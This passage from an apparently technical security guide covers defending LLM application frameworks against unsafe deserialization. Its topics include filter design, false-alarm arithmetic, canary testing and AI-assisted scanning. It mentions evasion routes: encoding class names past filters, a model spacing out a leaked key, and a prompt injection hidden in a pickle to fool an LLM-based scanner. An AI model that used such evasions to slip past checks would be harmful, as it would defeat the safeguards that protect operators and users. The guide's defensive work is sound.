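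Incoming connections need limits too. vLLM's security guide recommends a firewall that admits traffic only to the port for client requests, with a proxy in front that forwards only requests for chosen addresses. An operator can set this up correctly and still be exposed. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM interface that operators gave a private network address. PyTorch ignored the address and listened on every network interface, and the code behind the socket unpickled what it received. Operators could have found the problem by connecting from a machine outside the private network, but not by reading the configuration.

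Isolation also depends on the other machines on the network being trustworthy. According to NVD, an attacker on the local network could exploit the unrepaired flaw in vLLM's old V0 engine by redirecting the engine's traffic to a malicious machine. vLLM's maintainers recommend a secure network as protection.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

Gurple recommends checking a model's input and output for patterns that suggest an attack, and publishes example code. The input filter searches for LangChain's marker, certain type names, and the words "langchain" and "Bedrock" anywhere in the text, so an assistant using it couldn't answer a question about LangChain. In one of Gurple's test cases, the filter blocks the Python line that imports LangChain as a malicious object.

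A second filter scans the application's output for leaked secrets. The single fake OpenAI key in Gurple's demonstration sets off two detectors, one for OpenAI and one for the database Weaviate. The Weaviate pattern matches any run of at least 20 letters, digits, hyphens, underscores or full stops, so it matches the word "internationalization". The filter can also miss real leaks, because a model could write a key with spaces between the characters, and a constructor that sends a key directly to an attacker produces no output to inspect.

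Better patterns would reduce errors, but even a good filter can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of the million messages an application handles each day are attacks. A filter that detects 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless messages would catch about 18 attacks a day and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attacks | 18 | 2 |
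| 999,980 harmless messages | About 5,000 | About 994,980 |

Only about one alert in 279 is real. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take about 84 hours of work a day. If the filter blocks messages automatically, it stops 5,000 harmless ones a day and still lets two attacks through. For half of the alerts to be real, the filter could flag only about one harmless message in 56,000. The assumed false-alarm rate isn't pessimistic, since ModSecurity rejected 4.5% of harmless requests in tests by Yang and colleagues.

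A check on parsed data avoids most of these errors. After the calendar has parsed a request, this function looks for the marker as an actual key:

```
def has_marker(x):
    if isinstance(x, dict):
        return "$make" in x or any(map(has_marker, x.values()))
    if isinstance(x, list):
        return any(map(has_marker, x))
    return False
```

A message that only discusses `$make` is a string, so the function ignores it, and few ordinary users would send a dictionary with that key. The function also catches alternative spellings of the key. JSON lets a writer replace any character in a string with a numeric code, so `"\u0024make"` and `"$make"` are the same key after parsing. A search of the raw text for `$make` would miss the coded version.

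Yang and colleagues recorded a similar evasion on Jenkins, a program that automates software builds. Their first rule blocked requests containing the name of a dangerous class. The attacking model wrote the name in character codes, which Jenkins decoded before building the object. The next set of rules included a class filter that ran after decoding, and the model's four further attempts failed.

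The check has to use the same parser as the application. In *DITTO*'s tests, three model scanners failed on all seven files that an attacker had packaged so that the loading library would find the pickle but the scanners wouldn't. Because pickle runs functions during parsing, the check for it has to be inside the loader, as in PickleBall.

Text patterns are more useful for searching old logs, which Gurple also suggests. A false match there takes some of an investigator's time but doesn't interrupt a user.

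### Finding every deserializer call

A team can begin with a text search of its code and its installed libraries, since some of LangChain's own classes call `load()`.

| What to look for | What to find out |
|---|---|
| LangChain's `load()` and `loads()` | Which classes and secrets does the call permit? |
| The twelve uses in the December advisory | Does the application use any of them, directly or through another library? |
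| `allowed_objects="all"`, `secrets_from_env=True`, `init_validator=None` | Does the call still need this setting? |
| `pickle.load()`, `pickle.loads()`, `torch.load()`, `recv_pyobj()` | Who can write the bytes or connect to the socket? |
| `pickle_fallback=True` or a custom msgpack decoder | Can stored data select a less restricted decoder? |

For each call, someone then has to trace the data back to everyone who can write any part of it. The trace should continue through databases and caches, since the code that saved a value may be in another program. It should stop only where the data is converted to a string, has its unknown fields removed, or comes from the developers.

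### Testing round trips with random data

A random test can check whether a serializer returns plain data unchanged. For the calendar, it needs only a few lines:

```
KEYS = ["$make", "$plain", "text", "room"]
def random_value(depth):
    if depth == 0 or random.random() < 0.3:
        return random.choice(["Reminder", "Lunch", 12, None])
    if random.random() < 0.5:
        return [random_value(depth - 1) for _ in range(3)]
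    keys = random.sample(KEYS, random.randint(0, 3))
    return {k: random_value(depth - 1) for k in keys}
for _ in range(10_000):
    x = random_value(4)
    assert load(dump(x)) == x
```

The ten-line serializer would fail almost immediately, either by crashing or by returning something other than the original dictionary. The repaired one should pass.

The list of keys has to include the reserved ones, because choosing five printable characters at random would produce `$make` only about once in 7.7 billion tries. To trigger a loophole like LangChain's exemption for secrets, the data must resemble a saved object even more closely, so the test should also take real saved objects and replace one field at a time with random nested data. For a serializer with several formats, some values should contain broken characters that make the preferred format fail. A stricter comparison would also check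 types, because Python treats `True` and `1` as equal.

A perfect result applies only to data that passes through both functions. It wouldn't have revealed the flaw in LangChain's streaming code, which called `load()` on values that `dumps()` had never processed.

### Sending an inert marker through the application

To find such paths, a team can try to inject a harmless object into a test copy of the application. For the calendar, the object could be a class that only records its own revival:

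```
class Canary:
    seen = []
    def __init__(self, route):
        Canary.seen.append(route)
```

The tester adds `Canary` to the allowlist and loads one directly to confirm that the recording works, because an empty `Canary.seen` could otherwise mean that the recording failed. The tester then sends the description of a `Canary` through each entry point (a web request, a tool result, a document's metadata), with `route` set to the name of that entry point. Next, the tester reopens conversations, restarts the program and runs any export scripts. If "tool result" appears in `Canary.seen`, data from tools can become an object.

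In frameworks that make it hard to add a test class to every allowlist, the tester can instead make the reviver log the name of each class it builds and the code that called the reviver. During normal use, the same log shows which classes each call needs, which helps in writing a short allowlist.

Testing an attack route that passes through a model takes many attempts, because the model may copy the object's description correctly only some of the time. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

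Each layer of defence needs its own test, because one layer can hide the failure of another. Yang and colleagues repeated attacks with individual rules turned off. On Jenkins, the class filter alone stopped all four test attacks, the operating-system rule stopped two, and the request filter stopped one. With all three active, testers might have credited the request filter with stopping attacks that it would have missed if they had been slightly different.

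### Confirming versions and settings

An indirect dependency may not appear in the application's own list of requirements. A team should therefore use the package manager to check the installed versions of langchain-core, langgraph-checkpoint, vLLM and PyTorch inside the running container, not on a developer's laptop. It should also compare those versions with recent advisories. Gurple still recommends langchain-core 1.2.5 or later, but versions before 1.3.3 contain the flaws from May 2026.

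Developers also need to test their settings. According to a reply in the forum thread that sog started, LangGraph reads the variable for strict mode only once, when Python imports the library, so a program that sets it later gets no protection. A developer can check by saving an object of a harmless, unlisted class in a test checkpoint and loading it again. If the original object comes back, strict mode is off.

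### Automated and AI-assisted searches

Shifat and colleagues found no implementation weakness specific to language models in their sample of advisories, so ordinary tools for finding code flaws should be useful here. Many of these tools trace untrusted input to dangerous operations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) cites two projects, LLMSmith and AgentFuzz, as evidence that text written by a model can trigger vulnerable data flows in agent frameworks. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure how reliably such tools find object injection in those frameworks.

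The nearest results concern other kinds of code. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used a static scanner, which examines code without running it, on programs ChatGPT had written for users. The scanner flagged 30 Java programs for unsafe deserialization, and on manual inspection all 30 seemed vulnerable because none contained security checks. Twenty-one involved rebuilding objects, and most of the others had unsafe settings for reading XML. The study provides little evidence about flaws the scanner missed, but it's a good reason to include AI-written code in the search.

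A language model can also carry out the search itself. *Antares* (2026) includes a transcript in which a model examines Fickling, a security tool for pickle files. Working within a fixed number of steps, the model lists the package's public functions, searches for every call that loads data, and decides to read the safety checks for gaps, much as a human auditor would. One transcript can't show how often this method succeeds.

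DITTO provides measurements for malicious model files, but not for application code. It follows a pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones, extracts the parts that use unlisted functions, and asks a language model whether they look like normal model loading. In three runs on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it found every malicious file and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, the scanner PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4% of harmless files and Fickling flagged 99.6%, mainly because they judge a function by its name rather than its use. Because DITTO's language model reads text that an attacker may have written, someone who knew about DITTO could try to include a prompt injection in the pickle.
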